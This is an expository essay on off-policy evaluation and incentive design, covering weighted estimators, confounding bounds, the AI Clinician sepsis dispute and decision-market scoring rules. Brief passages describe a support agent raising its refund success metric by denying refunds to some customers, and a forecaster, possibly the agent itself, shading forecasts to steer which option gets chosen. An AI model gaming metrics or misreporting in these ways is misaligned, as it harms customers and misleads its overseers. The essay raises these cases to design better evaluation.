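| Always close | 0% | undefined (0/0) | 0% | 50% | 0% to 100% |

For "always close", the doubly robust estimate is the programmer's guess, because the log contains no closures to correct it. The estimate would have been 90% with one of the earlier linear models and 60% with the other.

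Doubly robust estimation can also estimate a belief's error. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) describes a version that first guesses the error on every missing rating, then uses the weighted errors on observed ratings to correct the guesses. It is unbiased if either the guessed errors or the propensities are accurate. But if a developer derives the guessed error from the forecast itself, the check becomes circular wherever the log is empty. For example, a 90% forecast that closing an account will work implies an expected squared error of 0.09. If the log has no account closures, the method would report 0.09 even if closing an account never worked and the true error was 0.81.

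### Long runs use up the data

The examples so far have one decision per ticket. An agent that takes many steps before its result is known needs a weight for the whole run, which is the product of the weights at each step:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. Suppose the new policy always makes one particular choice at each step, and the old policy makes that choice 90% of the time. The two policies are very similar, but a logged run is useful only if it matches the new policy at every step.

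| Steps per run | Chance that a run matches | Expected matches in 10,000 runs | Weight of a matching run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9,000 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 3,487 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 52 | 194 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.3 | about 37,600 |

At 100 steps, there is a 77% chance that no run matches, which makes the basic estimate 0%. If exactly one run matches and it succeeds, the estimate is about 376%. These absurd estimates average out to the correct answer over enough logs, so the method is technically unbiased.

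Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with real medical records in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Every four hours, their system chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs. A separate network picks one of eight proposals sampled from a language model. Because the model can output only a few valid codes, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every treatment under the new policy, but they had to estimate the doctors' propensities from the records.

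The test set contained 500 patients, with fewer than ten decisions each on average. Each step's weight was limited to between 1/20 and 20, which affected 47% of the steps. Even so, the effective sample size was only 1.9 patients, and a single patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. Even a simple network trained to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of only 2.46, because small differences from the doctors' choices at each step multiplied over the stay.

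Pei and colleagues nevertheless report that their policy beat the doctors by 0.214 on a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (survival), with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. This doubly robust estimate depends heavily on its outcome model because the weights leave so little effective data. They note that the outcome model alone also favours their policy, and that the two methods fail in different ways. But both use the same model's predictions, as they acknowledge, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They describe the results as estimates under their protocol, not as changes in mortality.

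*Per-decision* weighting, one of the corrections in *The Replay Gap* (2026), can reduce the problem by multiplying each reward only by the weights of the steps before it. This helps if rewards arrive along the way, but not if the only outcome is whether the ticket is resolved at the end. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses weights based on how often each policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. This avoids the long product because it combines evidence from runs that reach the same state by different routes. Like any weighting method, though, it can't cover a state-action pair that the old policy never visits.

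Sharing evidence between routes also does little to help an agent whose state is its full conversation history. Two conversations rarely have identical histories, and when the state includes every earlier step, the ratio of visits again equals the long product.

### When the action is a whole reply

The support agent's three options are a simplification. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a single reply is a long series of choices. If the new model gives each token of a logged 200-token reply a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the weight of that reply is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. As *The Replay Gap* notes, the number of possible texts is unlimited, so the old model gives almost zero probability to most of the replies a new one would write.

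*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured how badly this affects the estimates. Five versions of a chatbot answered the same 4,961 prompts. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four versions were an identical copy with a different random seed, a larger Llama model, the original model with a changed system prompt, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 scored every reply, and the study treated these scores as the truth, so it could compare each estimate with the score that the version actually received. It tested 13 estimators over 16,250 runs, with different amounts of data.

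For the three versions that differed from the original, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the log, or about 20 to 35 replies. The identical copy should have had 100%, because all its weights should be 1, but it had 26%. To calculate a weight, the researchers feed the logged reply back into a model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Small differences in how the service split or processed the text apparently corrupted the result.

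They then replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that depended on a cheaper judge model's score. This raised the effective sample size for the changed versions to between 82% and 95%. But the estimates ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

For the support agent, giving all 10,000 tickets a weight of 1 produces a perfect effective sample size, but the estimate for every new policy is then just the old policy's success rate, 71%. A high effective sample size means only that the weights are even, so the log may still lack the actions a new policy would take. Excluding the unhelpful version, Landesberg and Narayan's smoothed estimates had a typical error of only about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. This could be because the estimates stayed close to the old policy's average and the remaining versions were about equally good.

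Their explanation is a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate based on weights. Take a set of replies that the new policy typically gives. If this set contains a share $\alpha$ of the new policy's replies and a share $\beta$ of the logged ones, then

$$\text{standard error}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest spread of outcomes within the set and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their replies inside it. For the support agent and "always refund", the set is all refunds, so $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\chi^2$ is 0. The limit is 1.3 points, which the self-normalised estimate reaches. For closing accounts, $\beta$ is 0 and the limit is infinite.

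In the chatbot test, Landesberg and Narayan chose sets containing 90% of each new version's replies. For the changed versions, 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell into these sets. By the formula, shares this size raise the limit by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2.1, but the paper reports factors of 24 to 61. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from mismatch within the sets, not from how rarely the old policy visited them. Landesberg and Narayan also say they can't fully separate the effect of poor coverage from that of the corrupted probabilities.

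Generating new replies worked much better. Landesberg and Narayan had each version answer the prompts, scored the answers with the cheap judge, and used a sample of GPT-5 scores to correct the judge's scale. This ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust method that combined the new replies with the weighted log ranked 94.1% correctly, so adding the log didn't help. This approach suits chatbots because a judge can score a reply without sending it to anyone, but the score doesn't show what a customer would do after reading a reply such as "I have closed your account".

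For agents that act over several steps, some researchers simulate the new policy's runs with a learned world model instead of using weights, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does. Replaying the old log isn't a substitute, because a different action would have changed what came after it.

### Reducing a reply to a few choices

Landesberg and Narayan think weighting can still work if outputs are short, the new policy is very similar to the old one, or the agent only has to choose a tool. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) tried it on tool choices in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. Seven students used a language-model health coach that could read data from their wearable devices. The log contained 350 turns, and the students rated 280 of them from one to five stars.

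Ozolcer and Bae described each turn by two choices instead of weighting whole replies. The coach could use a web search, run code, send an email or use no tool, and its style could be concise or detailed. That makes eight possible actions, few enough for the log to contain many examples of some of them. The system hadn't recorded the probabilities of its choices, so the researchers fitted a model to estimate them. The model's probabilities were off by an average of about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 points for style. Fewer than 0.3% of the weights needed clipping at the limit of 50, a large improvement on the sepsis study.

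They used the self-normalised estimate for an objective score, based mostly on whether tools worked, and a doubly robust estimate for the students' ratings. The second estimate also corrected for turns that students hadn't rated. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the scores are combined. Always using a tool did worse than never using one on both the objective score (0.229 against 0.328) and the ratings. It scored higher only in the combined score, which weights the parts differently for students with high and low health literacy.

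Ozolcer and Bae also split the students into four groups by health literacy and confidence in their own abilities. For students with low literacy and high confidence, always using a tool lowered the estimated objective score by 0.315 and satisfaction by 1.436 standard deviations. Ozolcer and Bae conclude that averages can hide harm to some users, which is true in general. But there were only seven students, so at least one group had no more than one member, and the paper gives no intervals for these differences. They are a reason to collect more data from such users, but they aren't evidence of how the coach affects them.

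Reducing replies to eight actions also means that the estimate for "web search" is an average over the searches this coach ran and the replies it wrote afterwards. A coach with the same propensities but different search queries could have a different success rate. Ozolcer and Bae also treat each turn separately and don't claim to estimate how a policy would affect a whole conversation. If a search in the third turn confuses the student in the tenth, their method won't attribute the confusion to the search.

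### From averages to one rejected refund

Supervisors can use the weighted error to compare beliefs about refunds across all tickets or within smaller groups. Suppose the support agent forecasts a 60% success rate for refunds in a group of 2,000 tickets. About 200 of those tickets will have had refunds, so a supervisor can estimate the group's true rate with a standard error of about 3 points and correct the forecast. A group of 50 tickets would have about five refunds, and the standard error would be around 20 points. Smaller groups are closer to the situation the agent actually faces, but supervisors have less data in the log for correcting forecasts about them.

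The formula formally holds even for a group of one. Suppose the agent forecasts an 80% chance that a refund would resolve ticket 1, and it has a 90% chance of asking a question and a 10% chance of giving a refund. If it gives a refund, the forecast's actual squared error is 0.04 if the refund works and 0.64 if it fails, but the estimated error is 0.4 or 6.4. If it asks a question, the estimated error is 0. Averaged over the agent's random choice, the estimate equals the actual squared error. But the agent did ask a question on ticket 1, so the estimated error is 0 whether the forecast was 80% or 5%.

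## When the logged choices were not random: confounding and bounds

The weighted estimates are right only if the support agent chose which tickets to refund at random, or for reasons that appear in the log. Suppose half its customers are patient and half are impatient. Refunds resolve 85% of tickets from patient customers and 35% from impatient ones, while questions resolve 70% in both groups. The agent can tell the groups apart by how customers sound on the phone, and it gave 900 of its 1,000 refunds to patient customers. The log doesn't include the calls.

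| | Patient | Impatient | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Refunds given | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Refunds that worked | 765 | 35 | 800 |
| Success rate of the refunds given | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Success rate if every ticket got a refund | 85% | 35% | 60% |

The log is the same as before, but refunding every ticket would now resolve 60% of them. That is 10 points worse than asking, whereas before it was 10 points better.

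Someone who knew which customers were patient could correct the estimate. The agent refunded 900 of 5,000 patient customers and 100 of 5,000 impatient ones, so the true propensities are 0.18 and 0.02, and weighting by them gives

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\left(\frac{765}{0.18}+\frac{35}{0.02}\right)=\frac{4{,}250+1{,}750}{10{,}000}=60\%$$

Without a record of patience, an analyst would use a propensity of 0.1 for every ticket and estimate 80%. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the log. The weights average 1, the effective sample size is 1,000, and a forecast of 80% matches the outcomes of refunds held out from training. The doubly robust formula also gives 80%, because its outcome model and propensities both ignore patience.

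The assumption that fails here is *no hidden confounding*, which statisticians also call ignorability or unconfoundedness:

$$Y(a)\perp A\mid X\quad\text{for every action } a$$

The assumption is that, among tickets that look the same in the log, the agent's choice gives no further information about how well any action would work. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) says this assumption cannot be verified from offline data and is often violated in practice.

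### Which logs satisfy the assumption

Engineers have an advantage over medical researchers here because they can build the process that makes the choices. Suppose the agent's program computes action probabilities from the situation $x$ alone, draws an action at random using those probabilities, and logs both $x$ and the probabilities. Nothing else influenced the choice, so the assumption holds by design. It holds even if a language model gives fewer refunds to customers whose wording is impatient, because the wording is part of $x$ and the recorded probabilities already reflect it.

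The analysis also has to keep whatever part of $x$ mattered. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warn in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that reducing a long history to a few features, as analysts often do, can bring confounding back. Using records of patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, they sorted the patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a treatment for each. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. This shows how much a policy can depend on an arbitrary summary, though it doesn't measure confounding.

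The assumption can fail when a person has the final decision. If a manager has to approve each refund, the recorded probability is the agent's probability of proposing a refund, and the log may not include the manager's reasons for approving it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of a sepsis alert system covering over 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't, and the review presents this as evidence that alerts can help. But the clinicians decided which alerts to act on, and their reasons, such as how clear the case looked or how busy the ward was, could also have affected survival.

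Users can cause the same problem by choosing which model to use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. The model's ratings then depend on both who chose it and how well it writes.

Missing context is another cause. Doctors who move a dying patient to comfort care may withdraw other treatments, but the records may omit the reason. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns that a policy trained on such records may copy the withdrawal and make unsafe recommendations.

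Supervisors can create confounding by rewarding the wrong metric. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) reports that after New York published hospitals' mortality rates, hospitals had an incentive to treat the healthiest patients, and outcomes for severely ill patients became much worse. If a company rewards the support agent for the success rate of its refunds, the agent can raise that rate from 80% to 85% by refusing refunds to impatient customers. Wang and colleagues show that subtracting an estimate of what would have happened without treatment reduces the problem, but doesn't solve it if the agent sees more about each case than the supervisor does.

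### Bounds without the assumption

The log still rules some answers out, whatever the agent's reasons were. We know that refunds worked on 800 tickets. On the 9,000 tickets without a refund, refunding might have failed every time or worked every time. The success rate for refunding every ticket is therefore between 800/10,000 and 9,800/10,000, or 8% to 98%. In general, if a share $p$ of tickets got action $a$ and it worked on a share $m$ of those, then

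$$p\,m\;\le\;P(Y(a)=1)\;\le\;p\,m+(1-p)$$

These are *Manski bounds*, named after the economist Charles Manski. The earlier bounds on a single ticket relied on known action averages, but these bound the averages themselves. The average is between 63% and 73% for asking and between 0% and 100% for closing accounts. The width of each range is the share of tickets that did not get the action, so more data from the same agent won't reduce it.

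*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that such bounds need no strong assumptions but can be conservative. They are too conservative to rank refunds against questions, because refunding every ticket instead of asking could lower the resolution rate by up to 65 points or raise it by up to 35. When a log contains only two actions, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so Manski bounds alone can never show which action is better.

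### How strong the hidden factor would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* allows some hidden confounding but limits its strength. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) builds on a classic version by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. For two tickets that look the same in the log, the analyst assumes that a hidden factor can make the odds of a refund on one at most $\Gamma$ times the odds on the other. These odds are the probability of a refund divided by the probability of a question. A $\Gamma$ of 1 means no hidden confounding, and removing the limit gives the Manski bounds.

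The refunds' 10-point lead could disappear entirely if $\Gamma$ is as large as about 1.7. Suppose that some tickets are easy and the rest are hard, and that either action resolves every easy ticket and no hard one. The log would then contain 7,100 easy tickets, with 800 refunds and 6,300 questions, and 2,900 hard ones, with 200 refunds and 2,700 questions. The agent would have favoured easy tickets for refunds, with odds of 800/6,300 on easy tickets and 200/2,700 on hard ones, a ratio of about 1.7. Patience is a much stronger factor, with a ratio of (0.18/0.82)/(0.02/0.98), or about 10.8.

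The same reasoning gives a range for any $\Gamma$. Among the tickets that got a refund, refunds worked and failed in the proportion 0.8 to 0.2. Among the other 9,000, the proportion could be as bad as 0.8 to $0.2\,\Gamma$, so the lowest possible success rate for refunding every ticket is

$$0.08+0.9\times\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\,\Gamma}$$

| Limit on the hidden factor ($\Gamma$) | Always refund | Always ask |
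|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 68% to 88% | 68% to 71% |
| 5 | 48% to 94% | 66% to 72% |
| 10.8 | 32% to 96% | 65% to 73% |
| No limit | 8% to 98% | 63% to 73% |

With $\Gamma$ set to 2, the range for refunds misses the true value of 60%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that an estimate is trustworthy despite confounding when the range is narrow, but this is true only if $\Gamma$ is set high enough, and the log doesn't show how high that is. Recorded factors can at least suggest a scale. The agent in the earlier example refunded 18% of late-delivery tickets and 2% of the others, which is also an odds ratio of 10.8. When a recorded factor has that much influence, there is little reason to assume that every hidden one stays below 2.

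Long runs make the ranges much wider because the effect of confounding can compound. A factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions can grow to about 58. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, in applications to sepsis treatment and to a trial for autistic children, the ranges could still separate two policies with $\Gamma$ above 5 if only one decision was confounded, but stopped being informative at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5 if every decision was confounded.

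The ranges also depend on whether the hidden factor persists. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) derives worst-case bounds for hidden factors that are independent from one step to the next. It finds that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds if the factor persists, as a customer's impatience probably would through a conversation.

### Instruments and proxies

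Some logs contain extra information, such as an *instrument*, that can replace part of the missing assumption. An instrument influences the action and affects the outcome only through that action. Suppose the agent proposes a refund on a random half of tickets and asks a question on the rest. When it proposes a refund, a manager approves it if the customer is patient and otherwise tells the agent to ask a question. 77.5% of tickets with a proposed refund are resolved (85% for patient customers and 70% for impatient ones), compared with 70% of the other tickets. Proposing a refund therefore raises the resolution rate by 7.5 percentage points, but only half of the proposals lead to a refund. Dividing 7.5 by 0.5 gives 15 points, the true advantage of a refund over a question for patient customers.

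This works without any record of patience, but it applies only to customers whose treatment the proposal changed. It does not show that refunds would lower the rate for impatient customers from 70% to 35%. It also fails if the proposal affects customers in some other way, such as when waiting for approval delays the reply.

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that partly reveals the hidden one. Suppose the log labels each customer's tone as calm or not calm. The label is calm for 80% of patient customers and 20% of impatient ones, whatever action the agent takes. Among refunded tickets, refunds work for about 84% of those labeled calm and 70% of those labeled not calm. Each label covers half of all tickets, so adjusting for tone gives an estimated success rate of about 77% for refunding every ticket. The adjustment removes only about 3 of the 20 percentage points of bias.

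Knowing how often the label is wrong helps much more. There are 619 successful refunds with a calm label and 181 without. If $P$ and $I$ are the numbers of successful refunds to patient and impatient customers, then

$$0.8P+0.2I=619,\qquad 0.2P+0.8I=181$$

The solution is $P=765$ and $I=35$. The same calculation on all 1,000 refunds gives 900 for patient customers and 100 for impatient ones. This recovers the success rates of $765/900=85\%$ and $35/100=35\%$, and with them the correct answer of 60%. In practice, someone would have to measure the label's error rate on customers whose patience they know. Methods that use two proxies can sometimes avoid this step, but they need assumptions about how each proxy relates to the hidden factor.

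### A small experiment beside a large log

Choosing at random on a few hundred tickets can give a better estimate than thousands of ordinary records. If the company split 500 tickets at random between questions and refunds, about 250 would get a refund. The estimated success rate for those refunds would be about 60%, with a standard error of about 3 points, which is precise enough to show that the log's estimate of 80% is wrong.

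Jin and Syrgkanis study how to combine such an experiment with a log when comparing language models. They use three sources of data. The first is a large log in which users chose the model themselves, the second is a small experiment that assigned models at random, and the third is a simulator that reruns any model on a stored prompt. The simulator shows what a model would have written, but not how a user would have judged it. That information comes from the experiment, as the average score $r^*(x,m)$ for output $m$ in context $x$. The value of model $a$ in that context is then

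$$q(x,a)=\mathbb E_{m\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,m)\big]$$

They prove that the simulator and the experiment together identify this value. The formula doesn't use the large log, which can't supply $r^*$ because its scores for concise summaries come mostly from readers who wanted concise summaries. The theorem requires the simulator to match what the models would really write and the experiment to include outputs of the same kind. Scores must also depend on the model only through its output, and users' hidden traits must not affect the output once the prompt and model are fixed.

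The log can still help reduce noise. Analysts can train a scoring model on the log and use the experiment to correct it. Jin and Syrgkanis tested six methods on summaries that 20 systems wrote of 48 news articles. They measured *regret*, the average score lost by recommending the wrong system. With 2,000 log records and 20 randomised scores, the best methods that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised scores, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121.

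A method that used only the log had the second-best average rank. This doesn't necessarily weaken the argument for experiments, because the researchers created both the log and the experiment by resampling stored outputs, so they controlled how strong the confounding was. A real log could be much more misleading, and they recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.

The theorem covers a single exchange between a user and a model that keeps no memory. In a longer conversation, a user's hidden traits can affect what the model writes later, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

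### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these problems concerns sepsis treatment. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning on hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It sorted patients' measurements into 750 states, defined 25 combinations of doses, and scored survival as +100 and death as −100. In a second database, covering 128 hospitals, a self-normalised weighted estimate gave the learned policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones.

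Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. If the 750 states miss some of that severity, treatment will look worse than it is. Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found that in one weighted estimate from similar data, never giving fluids or vasopressors looked better than any other policy, including the doctors'. The only patients who matched this policy had received neither treatment, and they were healthier to begin with. The states may have missed some of the difference in severity, or there may have been too few untreated severe cases for the weights to correct it.

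They also showed that lower mortality at matching doses is weak evidence that a policy is good. As with the AI Clinician, mortality was lowest where the actual dose matched the one their own learned policy recommended, but the same was true for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Most of the doses in the data were small compared with the largest ones, so the patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones were mostly those who needed little treatment.

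Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same oddity in the original paper's results. Across 500 versions of the model, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. They argued that weighting lets a policy avoid difficult cases, because a patient's death gets almost no weight in the policy's score if the policy disagrees with the doctors about that patient. They also built their own version of the model, which recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

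Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this version used a different model and a different group of patients, and that one patient proves little. These objections are fair. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, but said the AI Clinician's estimate avoids this problem because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. That shows its policy differs from giving no drugs, but not that its score is free of confounding.

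Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that when their model simulated the doctors' policy, it predicted a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. But this tests the model's predictions only for the policy that produced the data. The support agent's forecasts of 70% for questions and 80% for refunds also reproduce its overall success rate of 71%, even though the refund forecast is 20 points too high for the average customer. Komorowski and colleagues described their system as a proof of concept and said it needed prospective testing before any clinical use.

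*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) considers clinical use still far off, mainly because of inadequate evaluation methods. It proposes changing a patient's physiological values and checking the policy's response against clinical principles, which can reveal dangerous behaviour without estimating any missing outcome. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which uses a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, warns that the reward itself can be confounded, because a patient's outcome reflects their prognosis as well as their treatment. Its stress test removes the part of the outcome that prognosis predicts, then checks how policies score.

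### Wide intervals in training and in audits

A range as wide as 8% to 98% provides very little training signal. If the developers penalise the refund forecast only when it falls outside the range, forecasts of 10% and 95% have the same loss, and this penalty doesn't push either of them to change. Training on the midpoint would produce 53% for refunds and 50% for closing accounts, but nothing in the log makes the midpoint a better estimate than any other value in the range. Training on the lower end would produce 8% and 0%. This is another form of pessimism, and as before, it makes the policy cautious but doesn't make the forecasts accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a similar method that subtracts the worst-case effect of a hidden factor from the Bellman target.

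The same ranges are more useful to an auditor. If the agent forecasts that asking a question on every ticket would resolve 90% of them, the forecast is wrong whatever the hidden factors are, because the log rules out anything much above 73%. A forecast of 80% for refunding every ticket could be right. But if the agent claims this figure is accurate to within 3 points, the auditor can ask what other evidence it has, since the log alone allows a range of 90 points.

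The auditor can ask people who know how the support desk works whether the agent or its manager could have favoured easy customers by as much as the threshold of 1.7. If nobody can rule this out, the company should randomise refunds on a few hundred tickets before it replaces questions with refunds.

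## Rewarding honest predictions about options that may be rejected

A company could ask a forecaster what each option would lead to and pay for accurate answers, instead of working from a log. The forecaster might be a human expert, a separate model, or the support agent itself, with a training reward in place of money. But the company will use the forecasts to choose an action and will see only that action's result, so the forecaster can influence which of its forecasts the company can check.

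A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. One common rule is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. For a forecast $p$ that an action will succeed, it pays

$$s(p,y)=1-2(y-p)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is the squared error from earlier sections, turned round so that higher is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$ expects a score of

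$$q^2+(1-q)^2-2(p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero if the forecaster reports $q$ and lowers the score otherwise. A rule is *proper* if lying never raises the forecaster's expected score, and *strictly proper* if lying always lowers it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that a flat payment of $5 is proper but gives no incentive to be accurate.

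The other two terms don't depend on the report. Together they equal what an honest forecaster expects to earn, which is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for a coin flip. This difference matters if the forecaster can steer the company towards a predictable option. It does no harm in weather forecasting, because a forecaster can't make tomorrow's weather more predictable.

### Talking down the better developer

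Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999 as a way to combine the knowledge of several experts. The experts take turns revising a public set of forecasts, one for each option, and the decision maker consults the final set before choosing. Each expert earns the score of their forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, which rewards improvements. Forecasts about options that are not chosen are not scored.

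Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how an expert can exploit this. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B.

If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the forecast for B. But suppose the expert reports last and gives 70% for A and 60% for B. The manager now hires A, and with the quadratic score the expert expects to earn $2(0.7-0.6)^2$, or 0.02, for correcting the forecast for A. The expert isn't penalized for lying about B, because B never starts work. The manager ends up with a developer who has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

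An expert gains more by lying when the earlier prediction is further off. In the 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues consider a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3, and can profit from correcting the solar estimate only if the company invests in solar. The expert therefore claims that wind has no chance, which leads the company to choose solar, and expects to earn 2/9, about 11 times as much as in the hiring example.

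### Why a fixed choice rule rules out full honesty

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) studies a decision maker who follows a deterministic rule, such as always taking the option with the highest forecast, and pays forecasters based on their forecasts and the chosen option's outcome. The paper proves that no such payment scheme makes honesty about every option a forecaster's strictly best strategy, even when there is only one forecaster.

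In the support agent example, refunds resolve 80% of tickets. One forecaster believes that closing the account would resolve 10% of them and another believes 40%, but they agree about everything else. Whichever number a forecaster reports, the company gives a refund and pays according to how the refund turns out, so both forecasters expect the same payment for a given report. If one report pays more, the forecaster who believes the other number would earn more by lying. If both reports pay the same, neither forecaster gains anything by being honest.

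A weaker property is possible. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call a rule *quasi-strictly proper* if honesty is always among the best reports and any lie about an option that the company might take lowers the forecaster's expected payment. Othman and Sandholm found such a rule for a company that takes the option with the highest forecast. If the forecast for that option is $p$, the rule pays $2p-p^2$ after a success and $-p^2$ after a failure, so an honest forecaster expects $q^2$ from an option that succeeds with probability $q$. That is 0.64 for a refund and 0.49 for a question, so the forecaster wants the company to take the better option. But the forecaster can report anything below 80% for closing the account without losing money.

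Even this requires the payment to treat success and failure differently. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) stresses that Othman and Sandholm's result also covers *symmetric* rules, which reward accuracy in the same way whatever the outcome. With one forecaster and a company that always takes its preferred option, no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper. For example, the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If two options have success rates of 50% and 25%, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69 because the company takes the first. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the company takes the second, and the forecaster expects −0.56 because that option's outcome is easier to predict.

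Othman and Sandholm found that, in a market with several experts, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy if the decision maker always takes the top option. This is true even when experts consider only their current forecast and do not plan to mislead others and profit later.

### Dividing the score by the probability

The way out is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide the score by the chance that the chosen option had. If $d_a$ is the probability of taking option $a$, the forecaster receives

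$$S=\frac{s(p_a,y)}{d_a}$$

Suppose closing the account would resolve 40% of tickets, and the company closes accounts with a probability of 5%. If the company always closed the account, a forecaster who honestly reported 40% would expect a quadratic score of 0.52. When the company closes accounts only 5% of the time, it scores the forecast only in those cases and multiplies the score by 20. The expected score is still 0.05 × 20 × 0.52 = 0.52. Reporting 0% would reduce the expected score to 0.20 in both cases.

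The company uses inverse-propensity weighting as a payment rule. As in the weighted estimates, the probabilities cancel, so the expert's expected payment is the sum of the ordinary scores for all the options, and the expert no longer gains by influencing the choice. If the manager hires the favourite with 95% probability and the other developer with 5%, an honest expert expects to earn 0.02 for correcting the forecast for A. Lowering the forecast for B to 60% now reduces the expected payment by 0.08, because the manager might still hire B.

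Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions the assistant seldom marks, unless those questions count for proportionally more.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every option has a positive probability of being taken. This requirement has a narrow exception when there is only one forecaster. One of Chen and Kash's rules takes each option with a probability proportional to its forecast, so the company never takes an option with a forecast of zero. Honesty is still strictly best, because a forecaster who reports zero for a promising option gives up the payment it could have earned. But with honest forecasts of 80%, 70% and 40%, the company would close 21% of the accounts, even though closing has the lowest forecast.

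### The cost of the random choice

A lower probability of closing accounts spares customers but makes the payment more erratic. The table shows the part of an honest forecaster's payment that comes from closures, if 40% of them succeed:

| Probability of closing | Score multiplied by | Expected payment | Standard deviation | Accounts closed per 10,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 10,000 |
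| 5% | 20 | 0.52 | 2.4 | 500 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.52 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.52 | 17.6 | 10 |

The theorem assumes that forecasters care only about their expected payment, but people who dislike risk may not accept such a gamble. The decision maker also bears risk. Chen and colleagues show that a market's maximum possible payout grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches zero. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that moves this risk from the market's creator to a third party. This helps the creator's budget but doesn't help the customers who lose their accounts.

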